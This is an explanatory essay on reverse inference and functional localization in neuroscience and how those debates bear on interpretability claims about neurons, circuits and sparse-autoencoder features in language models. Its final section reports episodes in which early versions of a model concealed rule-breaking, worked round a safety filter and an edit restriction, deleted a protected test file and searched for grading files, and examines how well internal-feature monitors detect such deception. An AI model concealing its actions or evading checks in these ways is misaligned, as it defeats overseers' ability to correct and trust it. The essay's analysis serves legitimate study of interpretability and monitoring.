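# What the neuroscience debates over cognitive ontology and reverse inference imply for claims that part of a neural network implements a capability

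## What is being claimed when a part of a brain or a network is said to have a function?

Functional localization means assigning a capacity to a part of a system based on what that part does while the system performs tasks. "Broca's area handles language" is a localization claim about the brain. "Neuron 1160 in layer 14 handles verb agreement" is the same kind of claim about a language model, an artificial neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Interpretability, the field that studies how such networks work internally, now produces many of these claims.

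Neuroscientists have argued for two decades over two weaknesses in how they assign functions to parts of the brain. The first is that categories such as "language" or "working memory" may not correspond to a single unit of brain function. The second is that a region active during language may also be active during many other tasks, which makes its activity weak evidence that someone is using language. How far either problem applies to artificial networks depends on what a claim of function means, and such claims can mean quite different things.

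### What a brain scan measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, by tracking the oxygen level of the blood in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Active neurons use oxygen, the body sends more fresh blood than they need, and the surplus strengthens the signal. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, tested this standard account by measuring blood flow and oxygen use alongside the ordinary signal in 40 people. Where mental arithmetic raised the signal, blood flow rose by an average of 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%, as the account predicts. But in about 40% of the voxels whose signal changed significantly, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction to the signal. So even the claim that a region was active is an inference, whereas a researcher can read the activity of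 an artificial neuron exactly.

The signal from a person doing arithmetic also reflects seeing the screen, understanding the instructions and much else, so researchers subtract the signal recorded during a control task. This comparison is called a contrast, and what it isolates depends on the control task. *Apples and oranges* (van Stee, 2025) reviews brain studies of self-reflection, most of which give people a few seconds to judge whether an adjective such as "ambitious" describes them. In some of the studies, the control task is to judge someone else, such as a friend or the president. In others, it is to count the adjective's syllables. The signal that remains after subtracting syllable counting should include activity from grasping the word's meaning and from thinking about a person at all, most of which cancels when the control task is judging a friend.

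A task is what the experimenter asks the subject to do, and a process is what is supposed to happen inside the subject as a result, which nobody observes directly. The two are easy to confuse because they often share a name. A task category is a label, such as "theory of mind" or "addition", under which researchers group different tests as measures of one capacity. The grouping can be loose. Van Stee points out that the Wisconsin card-sorting task counts as a test of working memory in some studies and of task switching in others.

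Any such labelling assumes a cognitive ontology, the set of mental processes and capacities that a theory takes to exist, together with the relations between them. For example, a theory that people read words by two routes, one through a mental dictionary and one through sound, has two decoding processes in its ontology. Klein (2024), in *Cognitive Ontology*, separates three uses of the term. The most common is the one just given, a particular proposal about which cognitive states there are. In the second, borrowed from data science, an ontology is a standardized vocabulary, which matters when some laboratories call a brain region "V5" and others call it "MT". Philosophers also use the term more abstractly, for views about what types of entity a cognitive theory may contain, such as whether it may contain processes or states, or innate modules or learned associations. The neuroscientific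 dispute, which Klein traces largely to a 2005 paper by Cathy Price and Karl Friston, is mostly about ontologies in the first sense.

Researchers reason between cognitive processes and brain regions in two directions. Forward inference goes from a process that a task is known or assumed to engage to the regions that become active. Reverse inference goes from a region's activity to the process that is supposedly engaged. Poldrack (2006) argued in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* that the strength of a reverse inference depends on how selectively the region responds. Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, reserves "forward inference" for the use of differing activity patterns to decide between two cognitive theories, but the wider meaning has since become the usual one.

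### What researchers can measure and change inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Most current models are transformers, in which each token position has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it.

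A layer's working parts are attention heads and neurons. Attention heads move information between positions, so the list at a later word can include information about an earlier one. Each neuron works within a single position. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to get its activation, and adds to the list a fixed pattern of numbers scaled by that activation. Pythia-1b, a small open model, has 16 layers, each with 8 heads and 8,192 neurons.

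A neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, and one concept may be spread over many neurons (Davies and Khakzar, 2024, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*). Researchers therefore also work with directions, which are fixed patterns across a whole list of activations. How far the activations lie along a direction is a single number that researchers can track like a neuron's activation. A feature is a direction that researchers treat as standing for one concept. Many features come from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations as the sum of a few directions from a very large set. A circuit is a set of connected parts that researchers propose as the mechanism for one behaviour. "Component" here means any neuron, head, direction, feature or circuit to which somebody assigns a function.

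Three tools supply most of the evidence. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. Given the activations for each word of "The cat meows for dinner", for instance, a probe might label the words as determiner, noun, verb and so on. Ablation replaces a component's activity with zero or with its average over many inputs, and the researcher then looks for changes in the output. Activation patching copies a component's activity from one run into another. For example, a researcher can run the model on a sentence with a singular subject, insert one attention head's activity from the plural version, and measure how much the model's verb prediction changes.

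Some studies of neural networks borrow the localizer from neuroscience almost unchanged. A localizer is a fixed contrast between two sets of stimuli, used to find the parts that respond more to one set. For the language regions of the brain, the contrast is often between sentences and lists of non-words. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) contrasted grammatical with ungrammatical sentences in seven language models, for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, the researchers took the 1% of units (single entries in the residual stream) that differed most between the two sets and set them to zero. This lowered the models' accuracy at preferring the grammatical sentence by 7.61% on average, while zeroing a random 1% lowered it by 1.68%. The average drop ranged from 0.76% in one of DeepSeek's models to 20.91%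 in Google's Gemma, so the units selected by the same procedure mattered a great deal in some models and very little in others.

### Four claims about one neuron

Suppose someone reports that a neuron is "for" subject-verb agreement, the rule that gives "the key is" but "the keys are". The report could mean any of the following, in rough order of strength:

1. A response claim: the neuron is active while the model handles agreement.
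2. An information claim: the neuron's activity varies with some relevant property, so that an observer could read the property from it.
3. A causal claim: changing the neuron's activity changes how well the model gets agreement right.
4. An implementation claim: the neuron carries out an identified step of the computation that makes up the capability.

The order is only rough because a part can affect performance without carrying relevant information, just as a calculator's power supply affects whether it can add.

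A real neuron shows how much these claims differ. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how pythia-1b predicts the verb after openings like "The keys to the cabinet", where a second noun stands between subject and verb. One of the neurons they single out is number 1160 in layer 14, the second-to-last layer. At the word just before the verb, its activation averages 2.88 over 96 sentences with plural subjects. That average is enough to support a response claim, but the neuron might be just as active in many contexts that have nothing to do with agreement.

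The same neuron averages −0.06 over 96 sentences with singular subjects. The gap between the two averages supports an information claim, because someone who saw only the neuron's activation could make a good guess at the subject's number if individual values stay near their averages. This does not show that the network uses the information. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), a simple classifier gets better at reading grammatical number from a transformer after its seventh layer, yet none of the circuits tested for subject-verb agreement substantially lowers performance when ablated. The paper suggests that several circuits may compute the number, so that losing one has little effect. The weak ablation result therefore does not show that the information goes unused.

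For a causal claim researchers have to intervene. Yao and colleagues measure agreement by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the correct and the incorrect verb. In the intact model this gap averages 3.48, which makes the correct form typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. They then overwrote a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head with average values, and the gap fell to 0.76, or about two to one. They call this 78% necessity:

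(3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 ≈ 0.78

In a second test, they gave the circuit the values it had when the model processed the matching sentence with the opposite subject. The gap changed to −2.29, so the model now preferred the wrong verb by about ten to one. This was 83% of the way to a complete reversal, which would have brought the gap to −3.48, and they call the result 83% sufficiency.

Both percentages are for all 19 components together, including neuron 1160. That neuron remained after the researchers pruned 21 candidate neurons by repeatedly dropping the one that mattered least, but this was a mild test because they dropped only three. A much sharper result for a single neuron comes from an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running memory. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*,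 zeroed every unit of such a model one at a time. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun between the subject and the verb fell from 92% to 48%, about chance. Removing the unit made little difference with singular subjects.

We can know that a component affects a behavior without knowing what the component does. When Yao and colleagues replaced the activations of all the neurons in pythia-1b's first layer with their averages at the subject's position, the probability of the correct verb typically fell by more than half. Doing the same in layer 5 changed almost nothing. They think the first layer's neurons may build the signal for the subject's number, but they also describe ablation there as generally destructive, and they left the layer out of their circuit. General damage to the model would also disrupt agreement, so the drop alone doesn't show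 that the layer has a specific role in it.

A claim that a component implements a capability has to name the step the component performs. Yao and colleagues divide subject-verb agreement into three steps: registering the subject's number, carrying it to the position where the model predicts the verb, and favouring the matching verb form. In their account, ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or other words. A head in layer 13 then carries the signal forward, and eight neurons in the last two layers influence the verb form. One of these eight, neuron 1160, adds a pattern to the residual stream that raises the probability of "are", "were" and "have" and lowers that of "is", "was" and "has". The claim would then be that neuron 1160 turns a plural signal from the layer-13 head into a preference for plural verbs.

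That description is much more specific than "the neuron does agreement", and it can be wrong in more specific ways. Five of the eight late neurons push towards the wrong verb form, and ablating all five widens the gap in favour of the correct one by about a quarter. When the researchers added an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", the circuit's sufficiency dropped from 83% to 42%. They suggest that the late neurons may contribute only to predictions that come straight after a noun phrase. If so, the description of neuron 1160's function should include that restriction.

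Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found a close counterpart in Gemma 2B, and their work shows what evidence is needed to connect one step to the next. They multiplied the output of an attention head by the input weights of a single later neuron, number 2069, and got negative values for singular subjects and positive values for plural ones. The neuron's output favours singular verbs when its activation is negative and plural verbs when it is positive. Most of the head's signal lay along one direction. Adding the direction found on English sentences to the head's output on Spanish ones flipped singular predictions to plural, which is causal evidence about the direction. For the neuron itself, they calculated how much its output contributes to the choice of verb, which is weaker evidence than removing the neuron and measuring the effect.

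### The parallel between the fields, and the question it raises

Several groups have noticed that interpretability researchers face problems familiar from neuroscience. Lindsay and Bau (2023) drew general links between the two fields. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, object to studies that locate a neuron with a causal effect but do not specify the neuron's operation. In the terms above, researchers who do this are presenting a causal claim as an implementation claim.

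He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend that researchers say which of David Marr's three levels of analysis a claim belongs to. The levels are what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. In their example of subject-verb agreement, the claim that a model can complete sentences grammatically belongs to the first level. The claim that it locates the subject, identifies its number and then chooses the verb form belongs to the second. Their example for the third level, which Marr called implementation, is "here is a set of neurons encoding the number of the subject". On the fourfold scale, that is only an information claim, despite Marr's name for the level. An implementation claim in the stronger sense combines Marr's second and third levels, because it requires an algorithm with identified steps and a component shown to carry out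 one of them.

Interpretability researchers can record every activation in pythia-1b, overwrite any of them, and rerun the same sentence as often as they like, which nobody can do with a person in a scanner. If a component responds during a task, carries information about it or affects performance on it, what else must be true to justify saying that the component implements the capability? And which of the neuroscientists' arguments still apply when researchers have this much access?

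## How strong is the inference from brain activity to mental process?

In 2004 a team of researchers scanned people who had the chance to punish partners for cheating them in an economic game. Punishing a cheat raised activity in the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Other studies had found activity there during rewarding experiences, so the team concluded that people find this kind of punishment rewarding. Poldrack used the study as an example of what he called an "epidemic" of reverse inference. He laid out the reasoning in three steps:

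1. In this study, area Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people were supposedly using process X.
3. Therefore, task A engages process X.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The argument has the form "if process X occurs, area Z is active; area Z is active; therefore process X occurs", which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Poldrack illustrates this with the weather. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, clouds appear on 30%, and it never rains without clouds. A third of cloudy days are then dry, so clouds don't prove rain. Similarly, the inference to process X would be valid only if area Z were never active without it.

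Still, clouds are evidence of rain. In this example, seeing them raises the probability of rain from 20% to 67%. Poldrack wanted to know how much observing brain activity raises the probability of a mental process.

### Restating the inference as a probability

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis once some evidence is in. Let X stand for "the task engages process X" and Z for "area Z is active", and read P(Z | X) as "the probability of Z if X is true". Then:

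P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) × P(X) / [P(Z | X) × P(X) + P(Z | not X) × P(not X)]

P(X) is the prior, the probability that the task engages the process before anyone looks at the scan. P(X | Z) is the posterior, the probability afterwards. The theorem is easier to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)

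The last ratio is the Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. Forward inference supplies only its numerator. If a region is active in 90% of memory tasks but also in 90% of other tasks, the Bayes factor is 1, so activity there is not evidence for memory. This is why Poldrack emphasizes selectivity, or how much more often the region is active when people use the process than when they don't.

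### How much activity in Broca's area says about language

Poldrack used the BrainMap database to estimate a Bayes factor from real data. At the time, it held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, each labelled by the kind of behaviour under study. He counted how many comparisons reported activity inside a 20 mm-wide cube centred on a point in Broca's area. An earlier study had found that point active when people processed either the sounds or the meanings of words.

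| | Active | Not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language comparisons | 166 | 703 | 869 |
| Other comparisons | 199 | 2,154 | 2,353 |

The region was active in 166 / 869 ≈ 19.1% of the language comparisons and 199 / 2,353 ≈ 8.5% of the others. The Bayes factor is the ratio of these two rates, about 2.3. If language processing was judged as likely as not beforehand, seeing the region active raises the odds from 1 to 2.3 and the probability from 0.5 to 0.69. By a convention that Poldrack takes from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 moderate, and above 10 strong.

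A prior of 0.5 is often too high, because researchers tend to use reverse inference when their task does not directly manipulate the process they are interested in, which gives them less reason to expect it. With a prior of 0.1, the same activity raises the probability of language only to 0.2. In the database, 27% of the comparisons concerned language. Of the 365 that activated Broca's area, 166 (45%) did, so inferring language from that activity would have been wrong more often than right.

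The table also shows that about four in five language comparisons did not activate the region, so inactivity in Broca's area is hardly any evidence against language. The Bayes factor for inactivity is about 0.88, which would lower a prior of 0.5 to 0.47. Inactivity may be common because a study that compares one language task with another can subtract away the activity they share.

The inference also tends to be weaker for larger regions. When Poldrack repeated the count with cubes of different widths around the same point, the Bayes factor was 4.5 for a 4 mm cube, 2.4 for 12 mm, 2.3 for 20 mm and 1.7 for 40 mm. From an even prior, activation in the smallest cube would raise the probability that a language process was engaged to 0.82, and activation in the largest would raise it to 0.63. Researchers often use "Broca's area" for an anatomical region with about the volume of a 28 mm cube, so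 many everyday reverse inferences are probably towards the weak end of this range. The Bayes factor for the 4 mm cube is a less certain estimate, however, because that cube has less than a hundredth of the volume of the 20 mm one and will contain far fewer activations.

The Bayes factor also depends on what else researchers happened to study. The 8.5% in its denominator is an average over all the experiments in the database that weren't about language. If the database had contained more experiments on some other process that activates Broca's area, the Bayes factor for language would have been lower, although nothing about the brain would have changed.

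### Neurosynth and the dispute over pain

BrainMap held only part of the literature. In 2011 Tal Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues introduced Neurosynth, which collects data from published articles automatically. *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* (Calzavarini and Cevolani, 2022) explains that the software extracts the brain locations each article reports as active and the terms it uses more than once per thousand words. The use of a term such as "pain" serves as a proxy for the mental process. For any location, Neurosynth can compare how often articles that use the term report activity there with how often other articles do. It then applies Bayes' theorem with the prior for every term set to 0.5. Poldrack, also writing in 2011, thought reverse inference could be very useful for generating hypotheses, especially when it drew on data of this kind instead of an informal reading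 of the literature.

Four years later, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, used Neurosynth to make a much stronger claim. The dorsal anterior cingulate is a strip of cortex above the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. It is active in studies of pain, executive control, conflict between responses, and salience (how much something stands out), and different researchers have argued that each of these is its real function. Lieberman and Eisenberger argued that these researchers had all relied on forward inference. Using data from 10,903 studies, they measured how strongly activity at eight evenly spaced points along the region was associated with the terms "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience". Pain was reliably associated with activity at seven of the eight points, conflict at one, and the other two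 terms at none.

They also offered an explanation for some of the earlier confusion. The location that Neurosynth associates most strongly with the label "dACC" is in the supplementary motor area, just above the dorsal anterior cingulate. Some of the activity that researchers had attributed to the cingulate may therefore have come from the supplementary motor area. This anatomical point doesn't depend on the statistics that followed.

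In *Still not selective* (Yarkoni, 2015), Yarkoni objected that Lieberman and Eisenberger had compared the terms by their z-scores. A z-score measures how surprising an association would be if the term and the activity were unrelated. A high score is good evidence that some association exists, but even a weak association can get one if there are enough studies. The score therefore doesn't measure how probable pain is when the region is active.

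That probability depends on the prior. "Pain" occurs in about 3.5% of the studies in Neurosynth and "memory" in about 16%, so a study picked at random is more than four times as likely to mention memory. Yarkoni gives the example of an 85% posterior for pain in the cingulate when the prior is 50%, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 5.7. With a prior of 3.5%, the same factor gives a posterior of only 17%. In most of the cingulate the posterior was lower still, at no more than 10%. Lieberman and Eisenberger had themselves warned that a posterior of 0.82 did not mean an 82% chance of pain, because Neurosynth fixes the prior. They favored fixing it because this stops common terms from overwhelming rare ones. Yarkoni objected that it removes information about how common each term is, which someone would need to infer pain from a scan.

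The two sides were partly answering different questions. Calzavarini and Cevolani note that researchers sometimes judge a reverse inference by its posterior, as Yarkoni does, and sometimes by its Bayes factor, as Poldrack did in 2006. The two measures can favour different hypotheses. Yarkoni says that the best guess for a study with cingulate activity would be "motor", a term that occurs in about 18% of studies. But if cingulate activity carried no information about movement, the probability of "motor" would still be 18%, ahead of pain at 10%. Much of its lead comes from how often researchers study movement. Yarkoni accepts that these frequencies are a poor guide to how often the processes occur in real life, and concludes that no neutral prior is available.

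Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2016), in *Pain in the ACC?*, checked the claim by reading titles and abstracts instead of relying on word counts. They chose a point that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found to be highly selective for pain. Of the 647 studies that reported activity within 8 mm of it, they sorted the first 240 by topic. Pain was the topic of 12%. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* (2018) reports the shares for other topics as 19% for attention, 12% each for emotion and memory, and 8% for language. Studies of cognition made up half of the total.

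A 12% share is too small to justify inferring pain from activity in the region, but it is more than three times the share of all Neurosynth studies that use the word "pain". The comparison is rough because one figure comes from sorting abstracts and the other from counting words. Still, it suggests that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found a real association, which they mistakenly called selectivity.

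The other half of the dispute was over the meaning of "selective". In their reply to Yarkoni, they explained that they meant pain was a more reliable source of activity in the region than the other terms of interest. Yarkoni objects that this definition lets researchers make almost any region selective for almost anything by choosing which terms interest them. Fear, reward and control of the body's automatic functions also had robust associations with the cingulate in Neurosynth, but none was among the four main terms. By the same method, he suggests, one paper could announce that the temporoparietal junction is selective for theory of mind, and another that it is selective for the perception of biological motion. Under the stricter test he proposes, a region is selective for a function if it has a robust association with that function and a negligible one with all the readily available alternatives,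 which must include the main candidates from the literature.

Lieberman and Eisenberger partly answered this in their original paper. They had also ranked every psychological term in the database at each of the eight points, and "pain" came first at six of them. But they again ranked the terms by z-score, and one term can come first even when many others also have robust associations. They also replied that fear and automatic bodily responses belong to the same family as pain, since the cingulate may respond to distress in general. If so, the evidence supports a claim about distress, and "selective for pain" is the wrong description. They themselves point out in their paper that training a classifier to tell pain from working memory by patterns of brain activity could not show that the cingulate is selective for either one relative to all the untested accounts.

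### What the defences of reverse inference rescue

The philosopher Edouard Machery argued in 2014 that a reverse inference should compare two stated hypotheses by how probable each makes the observed activity. This comparison shows only which hypothesis the activity favours, so it requires neither a prior nor a full list of alternatives. Suppose one theory is that people solve a puzzle by forming a mental image, and another is that they do it by talking to themselves. If a region is active in 60% of tasks that involve imagery and 10% of those that involve inner speech, activity there favours the first theory by a factor of six. Fifty other processes could also activate the region without changing this ratio, because neither theory involves them.

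Machery's approach supports many inferences that would be weak on Poldrack's analysis, and it replaces the vague "not X" with a definite rival. But its conclusions are only comparative. Activity that favours imagery over inner speech by six to one doesn't make imagery probable, since imagery may have been very unlikely to begin with, or both theories may be wrong. Lieberman and Eisenberger could have used this approach to argue that cingulate activity favours pain over conflict, but they would have needed the rates of activity for the two processes, and their paper's title would have had to be much more modest.

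A second defence narrows the range of tasks instead of the conclusion. Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, proposed that researchers should estimate a region's selectivity within a particular task. A region may respond to dozens of mental processes overall, but to only one of the two or three plausibly involved in reading a word. Poldrack's formula already allowed for this, since he noted that the prior should always depend on the task. Poldrack and Wagner (2004), in *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?*, had presented reverse inference as a useful tool. Their example was the prefrontal cortex, where processing the sounds of words and processing their meanings are consistently associated with different patterns of activity.

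In *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* (Poldrack, 2013), written when Hutzler's paper first appeared online, Poldrack accepts Hutzler's analysis but doubts that it helps much in practice. Researchers rarely base a reverse inference on earlier data from the same task. They usually make one in an area where they don't know what to expect and the relevant rates don't exist. Hutzler's approach also needs earlier experiments in which researchers independently knew when people were using the process. Poldrack agrees that "fallacy" is the wrong word, and says he would never use the phrase "reverse inference fallacy" in a peer review, where it had begun to appear.

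Calzavarini and Cevolani observe that scientists use invalid arguments of this form all the time. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this reasoning abduction. We notice a surprising fact, see that some hypothesis would explain it, and conclude that there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true. Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish strong reverse inference, in which researchers accept a mental process as the best available explanation of the activity, from weak reverse inference, in which they only pick it out as worth testing. Calzavarini and Cevolani treat the cingulate paper as a "spectacular" case of the strong kind, open to the standard objection that the best explanation on a list may still be bad if the right one isn't there. But they think Yarkoni's pessimism about strong reverse inference goes too far, because neuroscientists have barely begun to discuss which measure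 should decide between explanations.

In their examples of the weak kind, researchers use the same tools for the more modest aim of generating hypotheses. Xenophontos and colleagues compared the brains of 301 people with unusual numbers of sex chromosomes and found that additional chromosomes were associated with thicker cortex in some regions and thinner cortex in others. The team used Neurosynth to link the thinner regions to vision, movement, arithmetic and attention, which gave them a short list of abilities to investigate. Genon and colleagues found that one part of the premotor cortex was associated with long-term memory, imagining scenes and deception. To explain this odd combination, they proposed that the region handles sequences, a function that was not among the labels in their database.

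None of the criticisms in the cingulate dispute apply to weak reverse inference, because it makes no claim about what people were doing in the scanner, but this also means it can't settle which mental process was involved. Xenophontos and colleagues say further imaging studies must test their suggestions, and Genon and colleagues call theirs speculation. The method's value for discovery depends on how often its suggestions hold up in later experiments, which we can't tell from these examples.

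### Reverse inference in the study of moral judgment

Strong reverse inferences can support a theory for decades. In a 2001 study, Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people as they considered moral dilemmas. In one, you can save five people from a runaway train by pulling a lever that diverts it towards one person. In another, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge into the train's path. Dilemmas like the footbridge one produced more activity in several regions that researchers then associated with emotion, while those like the lever one produced more in regions associated with working memory. These results became a foundation of the dual-process theory, in which a fast emotional process competes with a slower reasoning process that adds up the consequences.

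Quinlan and Cohen (2025) argue in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that this foundation is unsound. Researchers now discuss the "emotional" regions as part of the default mode network, which is often most active when people have no demanding task to do. Recent evidence links its activity to how much detail people are holding in mind, not to the emotional tone of the experience. The "reasoning" regions in the prefrontal cortex take part in working memory and in decisions of all kinds. If the regions are this unselective, their activity is weak evidence for either emotion or reasoning.

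In a 2004 study, Greene and colleagues found that the anterior cingulate was more active during difficult moral dilemmas, and took this as a sign of conflict between emotion and reasoning. They rejected the alternative that the region detects errors, on the grounds that an answer to a moral dilemma can't be an error. Quinlan and Cohen reply that people who are trying to maximize the number of lives saved can make mistakes, and would benefit from checking for them. The scan is compatible with both readings, so the choice between them depends mostly on an assumption about moral reasoning that the researchers made beforehand.

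Quinlan and Cohen also object to how the theory's defenders have handled unfavorable results. In one case, activity in a region associated with emotion accompanied choices to save the greater number, the opposite of what the theory seemed to predict. Greene and colleagues said that the finding challenged only an overly simple version of the theory. If a theory fits activity in either kind of region equally well, both results have a Bayes factor of about 1 and the scan can't support the theory.

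In 2006, Poldrack used Greene's study to show how researchers could strengthen a reverse inference with evidence from behaviour. People took longer to approve of actions like pushing the man than to reject them, which fitted the idea that approval meant overcoming an emotional response. According to Quinlan and Cohen, later work has discredited that reading of the response times. Poldrack had warned that behavioural data are open to the same problem as scans, since a slow answer can have many causes. The dual-process theory may still be right, but the brain scans support it much less than their prominence suggests. Evidence from patients with brain damage also bears on the theory, without any reverse inference, although the two sides disagree about what that evidence shows.

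### The estimate depends on the labels

All these calculations need a person or program to decide which studies count as studies of language, pain or emotion. Poldrack considered this the most important limitation of his own analysis. BrainMap divided language into only five parts (spelling, sound, meaning, speech and syntax) and memory into three, while psychologists' theories of both are far more detailed. Neurosynth has a similar problem because its word counts can't reliably separate types of memory. Wager and colleagues add that "salience" has several meanings, and that some researchers call the dorsal anterior cingulate by another name.

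The choice of label can change the answer. Lieberman and Eisenberger considered whether a precise term like "pain" might have an advantage over a loose one like "executive", which may cover several distinct processes in different places. They doubted this explained their result, because some precise terms also failed in the cingulate and some loose ones, such as "visual", had strong associations elsewhere. This is reasonable evidence against a general bias towards precise terms, but it doesn't show that "executive" is a single process.

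The same uncertainty applies to the Bayes factor of 2.3 for Broca's area. The region could be highly selective for a narrow part of language that the database doesn't record separately. Or it could be selective for something broader that language shares with music or planned movement, in which case many of the 199 "other" comparisons would belong in the top row of the table. Poldrack concluded that powerful reverse inferences would require a detailed cognitive ontology. He thought building one would probably take a consortium, like the group of biologists who produced a standard vocabulary for describing genes.

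## Does an active feature or a successful probe show what a model is doing?

Researchers who study language models now make reverse inferences of the kind Poldrack criticized. A prominent example is in Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026), which describes how the company tested a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. In rare cases during internal use, early versions of the model broke a rule and then hid what they had done. The *System Card* reports that features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes. Anthropic concluded that the early versions "were aware their actions were deceptive", even where their written output left this unclear.

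The argument closely follows Poldrack's three steps:

1. In these transcripts, certain features were active while the model acted.
2. In other text, the same features are active when the subject is concealment or manipulation.
3. Therefore, the model was aware that it was concealing something.

The gap between steps 2 and 3 is wider than in most brain studies. Researchers making a reverse inference about the brain typically use earlier studies of people who were supposedly using a process to infer that someone is using it now. Here, the inference is from text about concealment to a model's awareness of its own conduct.

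### How the features got their labels

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. For each concept on a list, it then automatically built pairs of contrasting texts and used them to find matching features, much as neuroscientists use a localizer. The list included deception, distress and reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by a method its designers didn't intend. The researchers added features they had noticed while reading transcripts. For the features it discusses, Anthropic shows the passages that activate them most strongly and the words they make more likely. Selectivity depends on how often a feature is active on other text, which those passages don't show.

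Anthropic used the features to search training transcripts for problems. It flagged any transcript in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set, sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and discarded those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People then read the most worrying ones. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer for files about how its work would be scored. This is what Calzavarini and Cevolani call weak reverse inference. The feature was used only to pick out the transcript, and anyone who reads the transcript can see the search, whether or not "strategic manipulation" is the right label for the feature.

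The claim about awareness is a strong reverse inference, and the evidence for it varies between episodes. In one, a database search accidentally showed the model an answer it wasn't supposed to see. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, but features associated with cheating and privileged information became active once the answer appeared. This timing is useful evidence because the task and the database were the same before and after. Later, features for avoiding suspicion were active while the model adjusted its answer to look less exact. But the model was also writing that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight". This written reasoning already supports the charge of concealment, so the features add little evidence.

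In another episode, the model got around a restriction on editing files and made its workaround delete itself. It said this would keep later file comparisons tidy, which Anthropic accepts is technically plausible. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time. They matter more in this episode because they are part of the case for rejecting the model's harmless explanation. However, code that erases its own traces looks like malicious code whatever its purpose, and the features may have been responding to that resemblance. Anthropic reports no experiments that changed the active features in either episode to see whether the model would behave differently.

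A third episode shows how much the interpretation can depend on other evidence. A safety filter blocked something the model was trying to do. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned a way round it. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, although the text mentioned none of them. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words, and its descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model getting round a check, "but not that it thinks circumvention is wrong". This is more careful than the general statement about awareness, which seems to cover the same episode.

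Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can invent details, and the verbalizer and the autoencoder sometimes disagree. In one training task, the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify it. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, but Anthropic found no active feature for graders. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer and suggested that the autoencoder might be too small to have learned such a feature. If so, the missing feature is no evidence either way, and the conclusion rests on the verbalizer alone.

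### One feature, opposite effects

Even a correctly labelled feature can be hard to interpret. Anthropic tested some features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. In one test, Anthropic used a transcript in which the model was searching for login credentials and steered with a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". Subtracting the feature reduced the searching, and the model did its task by ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount also reduced the searching, because the model stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount made the bad behaviour more common, and adding a larger amount led to refusals.

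Anthropic thinks such features have a "dual role" in that they encode both the idea of a forbidden action and a negative association with it. It also reports, as support, that the ten emotion directions most similar to the risky-code feature are all negative and intense. But the similarity is slight, with the top three scoring 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The steering results are stronger evidence. They also mean that someone who saw only that the feature was active couldn't tell whether the model was about to take the risky action or refuse to.

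### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose a feature fires on 90% of the transcripts in which a model is deceptive and on 1% of all others. These figures are hypothetical. They give a Bayes factor of 90, far above the 10 that Jeffreys's convention treats as strong evidence. Suppose also that 1 transcript in 10,000 is deceptive. A million transcripts would then divide as follows:

| | Feature fires | Feature doesn't fire | Total |
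|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct. An alarm makes deception nearly 90 times as probable as before, but deception is so rare that it is still unlikely.

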